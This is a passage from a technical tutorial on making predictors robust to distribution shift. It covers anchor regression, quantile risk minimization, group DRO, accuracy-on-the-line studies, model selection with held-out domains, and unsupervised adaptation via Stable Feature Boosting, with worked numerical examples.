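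where $n_e$ is the number of cases in domain $e$ and $\bar r_e$ is the average of $y_i - x_i^{\top}b$ there. The second term penalizes predictions that are too high or too low on average in a particular domain.

At $\gamma = 1$ this term vanishes and the method is ordinary regression. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the method picks the most accurate predictor among those with an average error of zero in every training domain, if any exist. If the domains differ enough and affect the target only through the features, this predictor uses the features' causal effects.

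Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that in a linear model, the quantity being minimized equals the worst expected squared error over all shifts that run in the same directions as the differences between the training domains and have up to $\gamma$ times their mean square. With $\gamma = 4$, for example, the method protects against shifts up to twice as large as those in training.

Suppose the linear example had two equally large training domains, and $X_2$ was one unit too high in the first and one unit too low in the other. Anchor regression would give $X_2$ a weight of $1/(2+\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 4$ this is 1/6, the best weight for shifts of up to 2 units. If the training domains differed only in $X_1$, the weight would stay at 1/2 for every value of $\gamma$, because $X_2$ never shifted in training. Anchor regression can allow for larger shifts than those in the training data, but only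 if they are of the same kind.

The method also applies when there is no separate correlate to drop. In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, a hidden variable $H$ raises both the feature and the target:

$$X = A + H + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \text{noise},$$

where $A$ is 1 in one domain and −1 in the other, and $H$ and the noise terms have variance 1. The true effect of $X$ is 1, but ordinary regression gives it a weight of 1.67, because $X$ also carries information about $H$. If $X$ shifts by $t$ in a new domain, the equations imply the following errors.

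| Method | Weight on $X$ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.67 | $3.2+0.44t^2$ |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma=5$ | 1.29 | $4.0+0.08t^2$ |
| True causal effect | 1 | 5 |

Ordinary regression predicts best for shifts below about 1.5, the causal effect for shifts above about 3.5, and anchor regression in between. In another example, where the shift affects the hidden variable, the true causal effect predicts worse than both ordinary regression and anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$, however large the shift is.

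If the data are normally distributed, $\gamma$ in anchor regression also corresponds to a quantile of the error across anchor values. Setting $\gamma$ to about 2.7 minimizes the level that the error stays within for 90% of anchor values, and setting it to about 3.8 does the same for 95%.

### Tests on real data

Rothenhäusler and colleagues tried the method on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They predicted rentals from temperature, humidity and wind speed, and treated each day as a separate domain. A $\gamma$ of about 2 gave the lowest 90th-percentile error across days, about 10% below that of ordinary regression. Large values of $\gamma$ slightly increased the error on the easier days, as expected from the theory. The researchers picked the best $\gamma$ using the test days, so a value chosen in advance would probably give a smaller gain.

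Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, using records of about 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases in the United States, Europe and China. They trained on six of the databases, leaving each out in turn for testing. They used the other three only for testing because they were so different; one, for example, came from a Chinese children's hospital. They also built a nonlinear version of the method from decision trees, but this version lacks the linear one's guarantees.

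One task was to predict a patient's level of creatinine, a measure of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. With a well-chosen $\gamma$, the tree version reduced the squared error by about 1% in four of the databases and by about 3% in the children's hospital database. The linear version reduced it by 1 to 3% in three databases, including the children's hospital's. On the other tasks, predictions improved for some databases and not others.

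Londschien and colleagues judged whether such small gains matter by asking how many local patients are needed to train an equally good model from scratch. In several databases, the best setting of anchor regression roughly doubled that number, which makes a 1% gain look more worthwhile. But for the children's hospital, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match even the improved model. A hospital that different would gain more from collecting a little local data than from a better value of $\gamma$.

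The theory assumes that the noise is the same everywhere, so the largest errors come from the largest shifts. In the study's data, however, errors differed between hospitals by much more than any gain from the method, and the hospital with the largest error was not necessarily the one with the largest shift. The method still tended to help most in the least familiar databases, where protection matters most.

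In quantile risk minimization, Eastwood and colleagues record a predictor's error in each training domain and fit a smooth probability distribution to those errors. The distribution extends beyond the largest error seen, and training lowers its $\alpha$-quantile. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the method favours predictors with the same error in every domain, and under further conditions it recovers the causal predictor.

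On the published coloured digits, the method reached 71.4% accuracy in the test domain, compared with 27.9% for ordinary training and 72.1% for a network trained on grey images. Without an initial period of ordinary training, the method reached only 53.4%. With just two training domains, $\alpha$ can't be a meaningful probability and acts more like the strength of a penalty on unequal errors.

Two larger datasets have enough domains for quantiles to be meaningful. One contains animal photographs from 243 training cameras and 48 test cameras. The other contains molecules, grouped into about 45,000 training domains and 44,000 test domains. The table gives errors in the test domains.

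| Training | Cameras, average | Cameras, 90% quantile | Cameras, worst | Molecules, average | Molecules, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 | 0.051 | 16.04 |
| Quantile, $\alpha=0.5$ | 1.11 | 2.15 | 4.11 | 0.052 | 11.33 |
| Quantile, $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 | 0.052 | 10.81 |
| Quantile, $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 | 0.053 | 7.16 |

On the molecules, the method slightly raised the average error but cut the worst error by more than half. But the test domains contain 3.6 molecules on average, so the worst error may come from only a handful of molecules. On the cameras, the method improved both the average and the worst error, which would not be expected from a simple trade-off between the two. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the test cameras may be harder than the training cameras, or too few to be representative. Neither test measured whether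 the networks relied less on backgrounds or other correlates.

The paper's comparison with invariant risk minimization on the molecule data is unusable because the published quantiles are identical to those for the camera data, and the smallest quantile is larger than the reported average.

### Choosing the bound

The usual way to choose $\gamma$ is to leave out whole domains in turn and keep the value that gives the best predictions on them. Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend this method, with the error quantile chosen beforehand, but it works only if future differences resemble past ones. In the intensive-care study, this method usually selected a $\gamma$ between 1 and 4. Londschien and colleagues consider that reasonable for hospitals like those in training but too small for the three unusual databases. Choosing the value with the lowest worst-case error instead would not solve this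 problem, since the worst hospital may just be the one whose patients are hardest to predict.

Setting $\gamma$ from an estimate of the likely shift is also difficult, because the best $\gamma$ for the same expected shift can vary with the other settings. In the linear models, making an ordinary penalty on large weights ten times stronger reduced the best $\gamma$ by a factor of about ten.

Some robust methods set a limit on the distance between the training distribution and the future one. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that a limit wide enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence may depend on unknown constants and be far too cautious. Such a limit also mainly accounts for the uncertainty of a finite sample, so a hospital can't use it to learn how different its next scanner will be.

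When past domains are a poor guide, the builder can set the bound in the units of the feature itself. Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out that planning for extra measurement noise in a feature amounts to adding a penalty to the training error, equal to the noise variance times the square of the feature's weight. In the linear example, this means minimizing

$$\text{training error}+s^2w^2,$$

which gives the weight $1/(2+s^2)$ even if $X_2$ never shifted in training. If engineers think that recalibration could move the readings by up to 2 units, then $s^2 = 4$ and the weight is 1/6. The penalty applies only to the suspect feature, so it doesn't shrink the weights of the causes.

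The estimate need not be exact. A weight based on a guess of $b^2$ still beats dropping the correlate $X_2$ as long as the true mean square is below $2+2b^2$. If the guess is 4, dropping $X_2$ is better only when the true mean square exceeds 10.

Someone who can't even roughly guess the size of the shift can compare how different bounds on it affect the error. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2025) shows that varying the bound traces a curve of nearly the best available trade-offs between ordinary performance and robustness, which can help in choosing one. In the linear example, reducing the weight from 1/2 to 1/4 raises the error without a shift from 0.5 to 0.625 and lowers the error at $s^2 = 4$ from 1.5 to 0.875. Reducing it from 1/4 to zero raises both errors to 1. A modest reduction is therefore worthwhile here even if a shift is fairly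 unlikely, but removing the correlate makes sense only if much larger shifts are possible.

### Paying for shifts that never come

The main objection to worst-case criteria is that a decision made for the worst case may perform poorly if that case doesn't occur. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) makes this objection and adds that a worst-case guarantee becomes empty when the worst case is bad enough. In the example with a 10% chance of a shift, planning for the worst case raises the error from 0.50 to 0.90 in the 90% of domains without a shift.

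Results on tabular data support this objection. In Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks, predictors that used all the features did at least as well as those that used only causal features. Eastwood and colleagues also consider worst-case predictors too conservative, because they guard against cases that are unlikely in practice.

Defenders of the worst-case criterion can reply that the alternatives need probabilities nobody has. Two training domains are too few to tell whether colour has a 5% or a 30% chance of reversing, yet the average criterion gives opposite answers for the two. Eastwood and colleagues accept that future domains are rarely independent draws from the same source as the training ones, since hospitals, for example, share funders and suppliers. They suggest collecting data so that the assumption holds, for instance by training on 100 randomly chosen US hospitals before deploying to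 all of them. This would make the quantile meaningful for existing hospitals, but not for a change that later affects all of them at once.

It also matters who bears the losses. A company that runs a predictor at 1,000 sites can offset a failure at one site with gains at the others, so average performance is a suitable criterion for the company. Patients at the failing site don't benefit from those gains. If their losses are serious and hard to reverse, limiting the worst-case loss is easier to defend.

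A compromise is to limit *regret*, the difference between a predictor's error and the error it would have had with the best weight for the shift that actually occurred. In the linear example, the weight that minimizes the largest regret over all shifts up to $s^2$ is

$$w=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(2+s^2)}}.$$

For shifts of up to 4 units, this weight is 0.17, while the weight that minimizes the worst-case error is 0.06. With a weight of 0.17, the error is 0.72 without a shift and 1.17 with the largest shift, each 0.22 above the lowest error possible for that shift. Using this criterion requires a bound on the shift but no probabilities, and the weight also falls towards zero as the bound grows.

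## Choosing between trained models with the data at hand

To apply any of these criteria, a builder has to estimate how well each candidate model will do after a shift. Often the only labelled data come from the training domains, so the easiest rule is to pick the model with the highest in-distribution accuracy. On the coloured digits, this rule selects the network that relies on colour, which does worst when the link between colour and label reverses. Researchers disagree about how often the rule fails on real data.

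### Accuracy on the line

Early evidence favoured the rule. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They tested each one on new data from its training distribution and on data from a different distribution. They then put the accuracies on a probit scale, which stretches the range near 0% and 100%, so that a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 51%. On this scale the models fell close to a straight line,

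$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}})+b,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

In one test, 1,060 models trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 classified a newly collected imitation of that dataset. The line relating in-distribution accuracy to out-of-distribution accuracy explained 99.7% of the variation in the latter. It explained 98.4% for satellite images from later years. For camera-trap photographs from new locations, it explained 88% among networks pretrained on ImageNet but only 54% among networks trained from scratch. Models usually lost accuracy in the new domain, but their ranking stayed roughly the same. On CIFAR-10, tuning a model, training it for longer or giving it more data moved it along the line.

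One dataset, Camelyon17, did not follow the pattern. It contains images of breast-cancer tissue from several hospitals, which stain and photograph their samples differently, and the task is to detect tumours. At a new hospital, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) studied a wider range of shifts. They fine-tuned over 31,000 pretrained networks and compared their accuracies on 172 pairs of training and test datasets. For some pairs, accuracy in the new domain rose linearly with in-distribution accuracy. For others, networks with nearly the same in-distribution accuracy differed widely in the new domain, or all of them failed there, or the two accuracies had no clear relation. But they never found that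 higher in-distribution accuracy systematically accompanied lower accuracy in the new domain, so they still recommended maximizing in-distribution accuracy.

A rising line is weak evidence that harmful correlates are rare in practice, though many researchers interpret these results that way. The models also differ in general ability. Among the ImageNet networks that Xiao and colleagues tested, the more accurate networks were better both at classifying backgrounds and at classifying objects shown against misleading backgrounds.

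### How the relation can reverse

A single correlate can produce both a positive and an inverse relation between the error in training and the error in use. In the earlier linear example, a predictor that gives the correlate weight $w$ has squared error $(1-w)^2+w^2$ in training and $(1-w)^2+w^2(1+s^2)$ in use, where $s^2$ is the mean square of the shift. When $s^2=8$, raising the weight from 0 to 0.1 lowers both errors, from 1 to 0.82 in training and from 1 to 0.90 in use. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the training error to 0.50 but raises the error in use to 2.50. Whether a study finds a positive or an inverse relation therefore depends on the weights in the models it compares.

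Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such a rise and fall in the Camelyon17 tissue images. They took ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained from different random starting points and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten random seeds and for one to ten epochs (passes through the data), which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all ten networks, more epochs raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital.

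The in-distribution accuracies of these classifiers covered a narrow range, so the researchers also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty for relying on the same features:

$$L=L_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\sum_{x}\sum_{i<j}\nabla g_i(h)\cdot\nabla g_j(h).$$

Here $h$ is the network's internal description of image $x$, and the gradient $\nabla g_i(h)$ is the direction in which classifier $i$ is most sensitive to changes in $h$. The penalty is large when two classifiers respond to the same features. The resulting models covered a much wider range of accuracies. As in-distribution accuracy increased, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell.

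Teney and colleagues showed how a study could miss this decline. They kept only the classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together. The decline disappeared, leaving a vertical line like one of the patterns Wenzel and colleagues had reported. Large differences between starting networks in accuracy at the new hospital hid the smaller trend within each one. Choosing models by in-distribution accuracy before comparing them has a similar effect, because it discards the models that could reveal a trade-off.

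Inverse patterns appeared in four of the five other datasets that Teney and colleagues tried. One contains abstracts of scientific papers in 172 categories, with training and test papers from different periods. There the trade-off appeared between training methods and between epochs of the same method. Another was Waterbirds, a set of pasted bird photographs like those described earlier, so it is weaker evidence of how often the problem arises naturally. Teney and colleagues accept that this frequency is hard to estimate. They also note that methods that use more knowledge of the task have beaten their best results on Camelyon17 in both domains, so the trade-off they found is not a fixed limit.

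The 2022 version of the paper, by Teney, Oh and colleagues, analyses a linear model in which the noise in some effects of the target changes between domains. Adding one of these effects as a predictor always lowers the in-distribution error but can raise the error in other domains. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that mislabelled data can also reverse the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. A model may give weight to irrelevant features to fit wrong labels, and a shift in those features can then make its predictions less accurate.

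### Whether the benchmarks test for the problem

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on unstable features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they checked still show the line, so they consider these datasets unsuitable for testing whether a model relies on unstable features.

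Suppose colour agrees with the label in 90% of the training images of coloured digits and 85% of the test images. Colour is still more reliable than shape, which is right 75% of the time, so models that follow colour more closely will score higher on both sets. The plot will show a rising line even though the highest-scoring models depend on colour. If colour agrees with the label in only 10% of the test images, the same models will form a falling line.

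Stanford HAI's article on the research, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), gives a medical example. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs in one dataset show a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A network that relies on the tube can score well at any hospital whose images also come from treated patients, but it will miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

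*OoD-Bench* (2022) separates two types of shift. In a *diversity shift*, the new domain contains new kinds of input, such as sketches instead of photographs. In a *correlation shift*, the link between a feature and the target changes, as with the coloured digits. Popular multi-domain datasets mostly test diversity shifts, which helps explain why so many benchmarks show the line.

Benchmarks built from real hospitals and cameras may show rising lines because correlates usually stay useful in new places. That is a reasonable inference about average performance in similar places, but a test set in which the chest tube is still informative can't show whether a particular model relies on the tube.

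### Averages that hide a reversal

Even when the overall line rises, some cases may follow the opposite pattern. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such cases. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which cases from the new domain each model got right. An algorithm called OODSelect then looked for the subset $s$ of a chosen size that minimizes

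$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{in}},\,\text{acc}_{\text{out}}^{\,s}\big),$$

the correlation across models between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the subset. The researchers measured the final correlation on models that had played no part in the search.

The chest X-ray models learned from four collections and were tested on a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 on all 71,433 test images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of them. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. In other datasets, the largest subsets with a correlation below −0.3 contained almost half of the online comments, a quarter of the camera-trap photographs and 6% of the sketches in PACS, a dataset of images in different artistic styles.

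These shares overstate how many cases better models do worse on. Suppose that when in-distribution accuracy rises by one point, accuracy rises by two points on 23% of the test images, stays the same on 67% and falls by one point on 10%. Overall accuracy rises by 0.36 points. Average accuracy on the 77% that don't improve falls by 0.13 points, although only 10% of all the images get worse.

The finding still seems to be more than an artefact of the search. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the selected images are not simply the hardest ones. The reversal also persisted, though less strongly, when the researchers used one family of networks for the search and another for the test. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* points out that a hospital that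 finds a failing subset can use it to improve the model for its own patients. The hospital would first need labelled cases from the new domain and enough information about them to work out what the cases in the subset have in common.

### Worst-group accuracy

If the builder already suspects a particular correlate, no search is needed. Every combination of target and correlate forms a group, such as water birds on land, and the builder can measure worst-group accuracy directly. Group DRO, short for *group distributionally robust optimization*, trains a model to do well on this measure. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write its objective as

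$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $P_g$ is the distribution of cases in group $g$. The average error over any mixture of groups can't exceed the error in the worst group. Group DRO therefore applies the worst-case criterion to shifts that change only how common each group is.

Sagawa and colleagues created Waterbirds to test the method. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show water birds on land. The table gives accuracy on new images, with each group weighted in the average by its share of the training data.

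| Settings | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Under standard settings, a large network fits every training image, including the 56 rare ones, so the training error is close to zero in all groups and group DRO has little to improve. A strong penalty or early stopping prevents a perfect fit. With ordinary training, the remaining errors then fall in the smallest group, where they barely affect the average, while group DRO spreads them more evenly.

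Group DRO with a strong penalty has average accuracy 0.7 points lower than the best ordinary network and worst-group accuracy 24.6 points higher. If water birds on land are the worst group for both networks, group DRO has the higher average accuracy once they make up more than about 4% of cases, compared with 1.2% in training. Early stopping raises worst-group accuracy by another 1.4 points but lowers the average by another 3.4. On CelebA, where the target was blond hair and the correlate was gender, group DRO with early stopping raised worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 88.3% and lowered the average from 94.8% to 91.8%.

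The method needs a group label for every training case, but not for the cases it is later used on. Someone therefore has to identify the correlate in advance and record it. The method does not protect against reliance on a correlate that nobody recorded, and a group that is hard to predict for other reasons, such as blurred photographs, can dominate the objective.

Later methods are designed to work without these labels. Just Train Twice trains a first model, treats the cases it gets wrong as the neglected group, and gives them more weight in a second round of training. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that training in larger steps can also help. It studies tasks whose core features determine the label perfectly in the training data, so the result may not extend to noisier tasks like the coloured digits.

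No robust training method consistently outperforms ordinary training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets and found that careful ordinary training matched or beat the others. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues cite later studies that reached the same conclusion on the standard benchmarks. But most of those benchmarks show accuracy on the line, so a method that stops a model from using an unstable correlate would gain little on them. Group DRO is worth trying when the builder can name the correlate and expects the rare groups to become more common.

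### Training against many cues at once

Nobody can list every misleading cue in the data behind a large vision-language model such as Qwen2.5-VL. Yang and colleagues built SpuriVerse, a collection of 124 such cues, by examining a model's mistakes. They took 11,225 questions, out of 55,911, that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o labelled 1,717 of these mistakes as caused by misleading cues, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For each of the 194, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

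Besides training Qwen on the generated images, they tried a second model and other sets of training images. The table gives accuracy on original photographs with misleading cues that were absent from training, and on ordinary questions.

| Fine-tuning images | Llama 3.2 11B, misleading | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, misleading | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
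| Original photographs with cues | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated images with cues | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated and ordinary images | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Fine-tuning Qwen on the original photographs improved its accuracy on misleading cues without lowering it elsewhere. Of the four versions of Qwen, this one has the highest average accuracy when fewer than about 26% of questions contain a misleading cue. The version trained on the mixed set is best between 26% and 35%, and the one trained on generated images alone is best above that. In the source data, reviewers confirmed a misleading cue in only 194 of 55,911 questions, or 0.3%. That count leaves out cues that didn't fool GPT-4o, but the true share would have to exceed about 26% for the mixed set or the generated images to give the highest average accuracy. A builder who cares most about the misleading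 cases may still prefer one of those two.

Each test used only about 25 of the original photographs, so differences of a few points mean little. A warning in the prompt is also worth including among the candidates. When Yang and colleagues told Qwen to watch for misleading features, its accuracy on the original photographs rose from 37.9% to 51.6%, and its accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall.

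### A selection procedure

The evidence supports the following way to choose a model:

1. Fix the decision criterion, then train varied candidates. Include full and restricted models, and save versions from several seeds and epochs. Don't discard any for low in-distribution accuracy alone.
2. Hold out whole domains, such as entire hospitals, and set one aside for a final check.
3. Build test sets in which the correlate is absent or reversed.
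4. Plot each candidate's in-distribution accuracy against its accuracy on these test sets.
5. Discard every *dominated* model, meaning one that another candidate matches or beats on both measures and beats on at least one.
6. Choose among the rest by the criterion, and test the winner on the domain set aside.

Holding out domains is worth the loss of training data. Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on other held-out domains predicted accuracy in a new domain better than any measure taken on the training domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends testing on several domains and avoiding networks pretrained on labelled images, since these networks may already have learned from pictures much like those in the test domain.

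Held-out domains can't replace the third step, because the correlation may hold in all of them, as it does for colour in both training domains of the published coloured digits. A poor score in a new domain doesn't prove that a model relies on the correlate either. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), a study of systems that detect faked speech, notes that a change in recording conditions can harm almost any model. Relying on a correlate causes more selective failures, so it is more useful to compare cases with and without the correlate in the same domain.

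*UNMASK* (2026) makes this comparison for text classifiers with data the builder already has. It takes cases where a cue is present but the true label contradicts it, and measures how often the classifier still gives the label that goes with the cue:

$$r_{\text{present}}=P(\hat y=y_k\mid \text{cue present},\;y\ne y_k).$$

If this rate is significantly higher than the rate without the cue, the classifier probably relies on the cue. When such cases are too rare, the builder can create some by generating or editing images, but should make similar edits to images that keep the correlate. Otherwise, the damage from editing will look like reliance on the correlate, as with the pasted backgrounds of ImageNet-9.

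The table applies the last steps to five invented models. Its last two columns give average accuracy if the correlate reverses in 10% or 30% of future domains.

| Invented model | In-distribution | Correlate reversed | Average, 10% reversed | Average, 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full model | 92% | 50% | 87.8% | 79.4% |
| B: full model, stopped early | 91% | 64% | 88.3% | 82.9% |
| C: reduced weight on the correlate | 88% | 76% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
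| D: restricted model | 84% | 80% | 83.6% | 82.8% |
| E: restricted model, smaller network | 82% | 74% | 81.2% | 79.6% |

Models C and D both dominate E, so E can be ruled out under any criterion. A has the highest in-distribution accuracy, but it has the best average only if fewer than about 7% of domains reverse the correlate. B has the best average from about 7% to 20%, C from 20% to 50%, and D above 50%. D is also best in the worst case. C is the best choice for limiting regret, because it is never more than four points behind the best candidate.

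With 400 reversed cases, an accuracy of 76% has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so the four-point gap between C and D could be partly due to chance. Testing every candidate on the same cases makes the comparison more precise. If accuracy is much lower in the final check than in the earlier tests, the builder has probably missed a kind of shift and should find it before deploying the model.

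Some methods estimate a model's accuracy in a new domain without any labels from it, which would make that check much less work. Researchers don't yet know where these methods work, so *ODP-Bench* (2025) provides 1,444 trained models for comparing them. Until researchers know, even a small labelled sample from the new domain is a safer basis for choosing a model.

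## Keeping a correlate and adjusting its use after deployment

A builder can keep a correlate and relearn how it relates to the label in each new domain, rather than fixing its use in advance. If colour agrees with the label on only 10% of the new coloured digits, the full model scores 10% and shape alone scores 75%. A model that reverses the colour rule, predicting "low" for red and "high" for green, scores 90%. But the builder has to discover the reversal, usually without labels for the new images.

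### Relearning a correlate without labels

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* introduces a method for this called *Stable Feature Boosting*. During training, a network learns to separate stable features from unstable ones. The method then adapts to a new domain in four steps:

1. The stable predictor labels the new cases. Some of these *pseudo-labels* are wrong.
2. A new classifier learns to predict the pseudo-labels from the unstable features alone.
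3. A formula corrects this classifier for the errors in the pseudo-labels.
4. A second formula combines the corrected classifier with the stable predictor.

Robust self-training uses the full model to label data for the restricted one, whereas here the stable predictor labels data for a second model that uses the unstable features. The second model leaves out the stable features because they already predict the pseudo-labels perfectly, so a model that had them would learn nothing from colour.

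Suppose that "low" and "high" labels are equally common among the new digits, and that colour agrees with the true label with an unknown probability $p$. Shape is right 75% of the time. If the errors of shape and colour are independent, colour agrees with the shape-based pseudo-label with probability

$$0.75p+0.25(1-p)=0.25+0.5p.$$

If colour and pseudo-label agree on 30% of the new images, $p$ must be 0.10. Predicting the opposite of the label that colour indicates then gives 90% accuracy, without anyone having to label the new images.

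The correction in the third step does the same calculation for each value of the unstable features. Let $a_0$ and $a_1$ be the shares of truly "low" and truly "high" images with correct pseudo-labels. Then

$$P(\text{high}\mid\text{colour})=\frac{P(\text{pseudo-label high}\mid\text{colour})+a_0-1}{a_0+a_1-1}.$$

Among red images, 30% have the pseudo-label "high", so the formula gives $(0.30+0.75-1)/0.5=0.10$. Without the correction, red images would appear to be "low" only 70% of the time. Colour would look less reliable than shape, the combined model would follow shape whenever the two disagreed, and its accuracy would stay at 75%.

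The method estimates $a_0$ and $a_1$ from the stable predictor's probabilities, so the predictor has to be *calibrated*. When it gives a probability of 75%, for example, it has to be right 75% of the time.

For the last step, write $\text{logit}(q)$ for the logarithm of the odds $q/(1-q)$. With stable features $S$ and unstable features $U$, the combined prediction is

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y{=}1\mid S,U)=\text{logit}\,P(Y{=}1\mid S)+\text{logit}\,P(Y{=}1\mid U)-\text{logit}\,P(Y{=}1).$$

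The last term keeps the overall rate of the target from counting twice, and it is zero when the labels are balanced. Shape gives odds of 3 to 1 and reversed colour gives 9 to 1. If they agree, the odds are 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. If they conflict, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of reversed colour.

Given enough unlabelled cases, the stable predictor only has to beat chance, but a weak one needs far more of them. In this example, 1,000 unlabelled images estimate $p$ with a standard error of about 0.03, the same precision as about 100 labelled images. If shape were right only 55% of the time, matching that precision would take roughly 30,000 unlabelled images.

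The same calculation can add a feature that was missing from the training data. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* suggests starting with a diabetes predictor that uses age and genetics, then using unlabelled data from patients at a new hospital to learn how to use glucose levels as well.

### When the features share their mistakes

The method assumes that the stable and unstable features are independent once the label is known. In the digits example, this means that an image with a misleading shape is no more likely than others to have a misleading colour.

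Suppose instead that the people colouring the new images never see the labels. They look at each digit and choose the colour that matches its shape 70% of the time. Colour then agrees with the pseudo-label on 70% of the images, and the formula gives $p=0.90$. In fact colour is right only

$$0.7\times0.75+0.3\times0.25=60\%$$

of the time. The combined model follows colour, and its accuracy falls from 75% to 60%. A colour with independent errors that really was right 90% of the time would produce exactly the same unlabelled data, so collecting more images can't reveal the problem.

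This risk exists with the skin-lesion photographs. A clinician marks a lesion because of how it looks, so a harmless lesion that looks dangerous may get both a mark and a high score from a stable predictor based on appearance. The mark would then seem to confirm the incorrect score.

The stable predictor must also remain stable in the new data. If 90% of the new labels were "high", a given shape would no longer imply the same probability of "high", and the correction would start from the wrong probabilities. *Should Bias be Eliminated?* (2025) extends the approach to domains that affect the labels as well as the images.

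### What the experiments found

On the published coloured-digit dataset, where colour matches the label on 10% of the test images, Stable Feature Boosting scored 70.6% before adapting and 88.1% after. A network trained the ordinary way scored 27.9%, and one trained on labelled images from the test domain scored 89.9%.

Separate runs measured what each part of the method contributes. One round of adaptation without correction or calibration reached 78.0%. Correcting the classifier and calibrating the stable predictor raised this to 84.9%. Using the improved predictions as new pseudo-labels, for five rounds in all, raised it to 88.7%, but the method's guarantee does not cover the repeated rounds.

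Accuracy after retraining depends heavily on which network supplies the labels. When an ordinary network retrained all its layers on its own predictions, it learned its own mistakes, and its accuracy in the reversed domain fell from 16.4% to 9.9%. A network trained with invariant risk minimization reached 87.2% by the same procedure. Stable Feature Boosting had a clearer advantage over this retrained network where colour carried no information, scoring 69.2% compared with 63.5%, though the invariant network scored 69.9% without any retraining.

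These figures are somewhat optimistic for a builder with no labels, because the researchers used labelled images from the test domain to choose the initial training settings for every method.

The gains on more natural images were smaller. On PACS, adapting raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points in each of the four artistic styles. On sketches, for example, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 71.8%, while ordinary training reached 65.4%.

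Stable Feature Boosting gained almost nothing on the Camelyon17 tissue images, scoring 90.3% against 90.2% for both ordinary training and invariant risk minimization. Tuning made a much larger difference, since a lower learning rate and early stopping had raised the two simpler methods from about 70%. The researchers expect their method to help only when restricting a model to stable features already improves its accuracy in the new domain.

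One simulation gives weak evidence that the method works despite shared mistakes, which violate the independence assumption. The stable input directly affected the unstable one, yet the method reached 88.6%, close to the best possible 90%. The researchers suggest that the dependence may have been weak in the test domain, or that a milder assumption may be enough. Another possible explanation is that the network, which received both inputs, learned to use whether they were equal. The simulation's equations show that this combination does satisfy the assumption.

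*Unifying Invariant and Variant Features for Graph Out-of-Distribution* (2024) applies almost the same steps to graphs, which are networks of connected points. It also depends on a stable predictor good enough to supply the first labels.

### Choosing a model by its confidence

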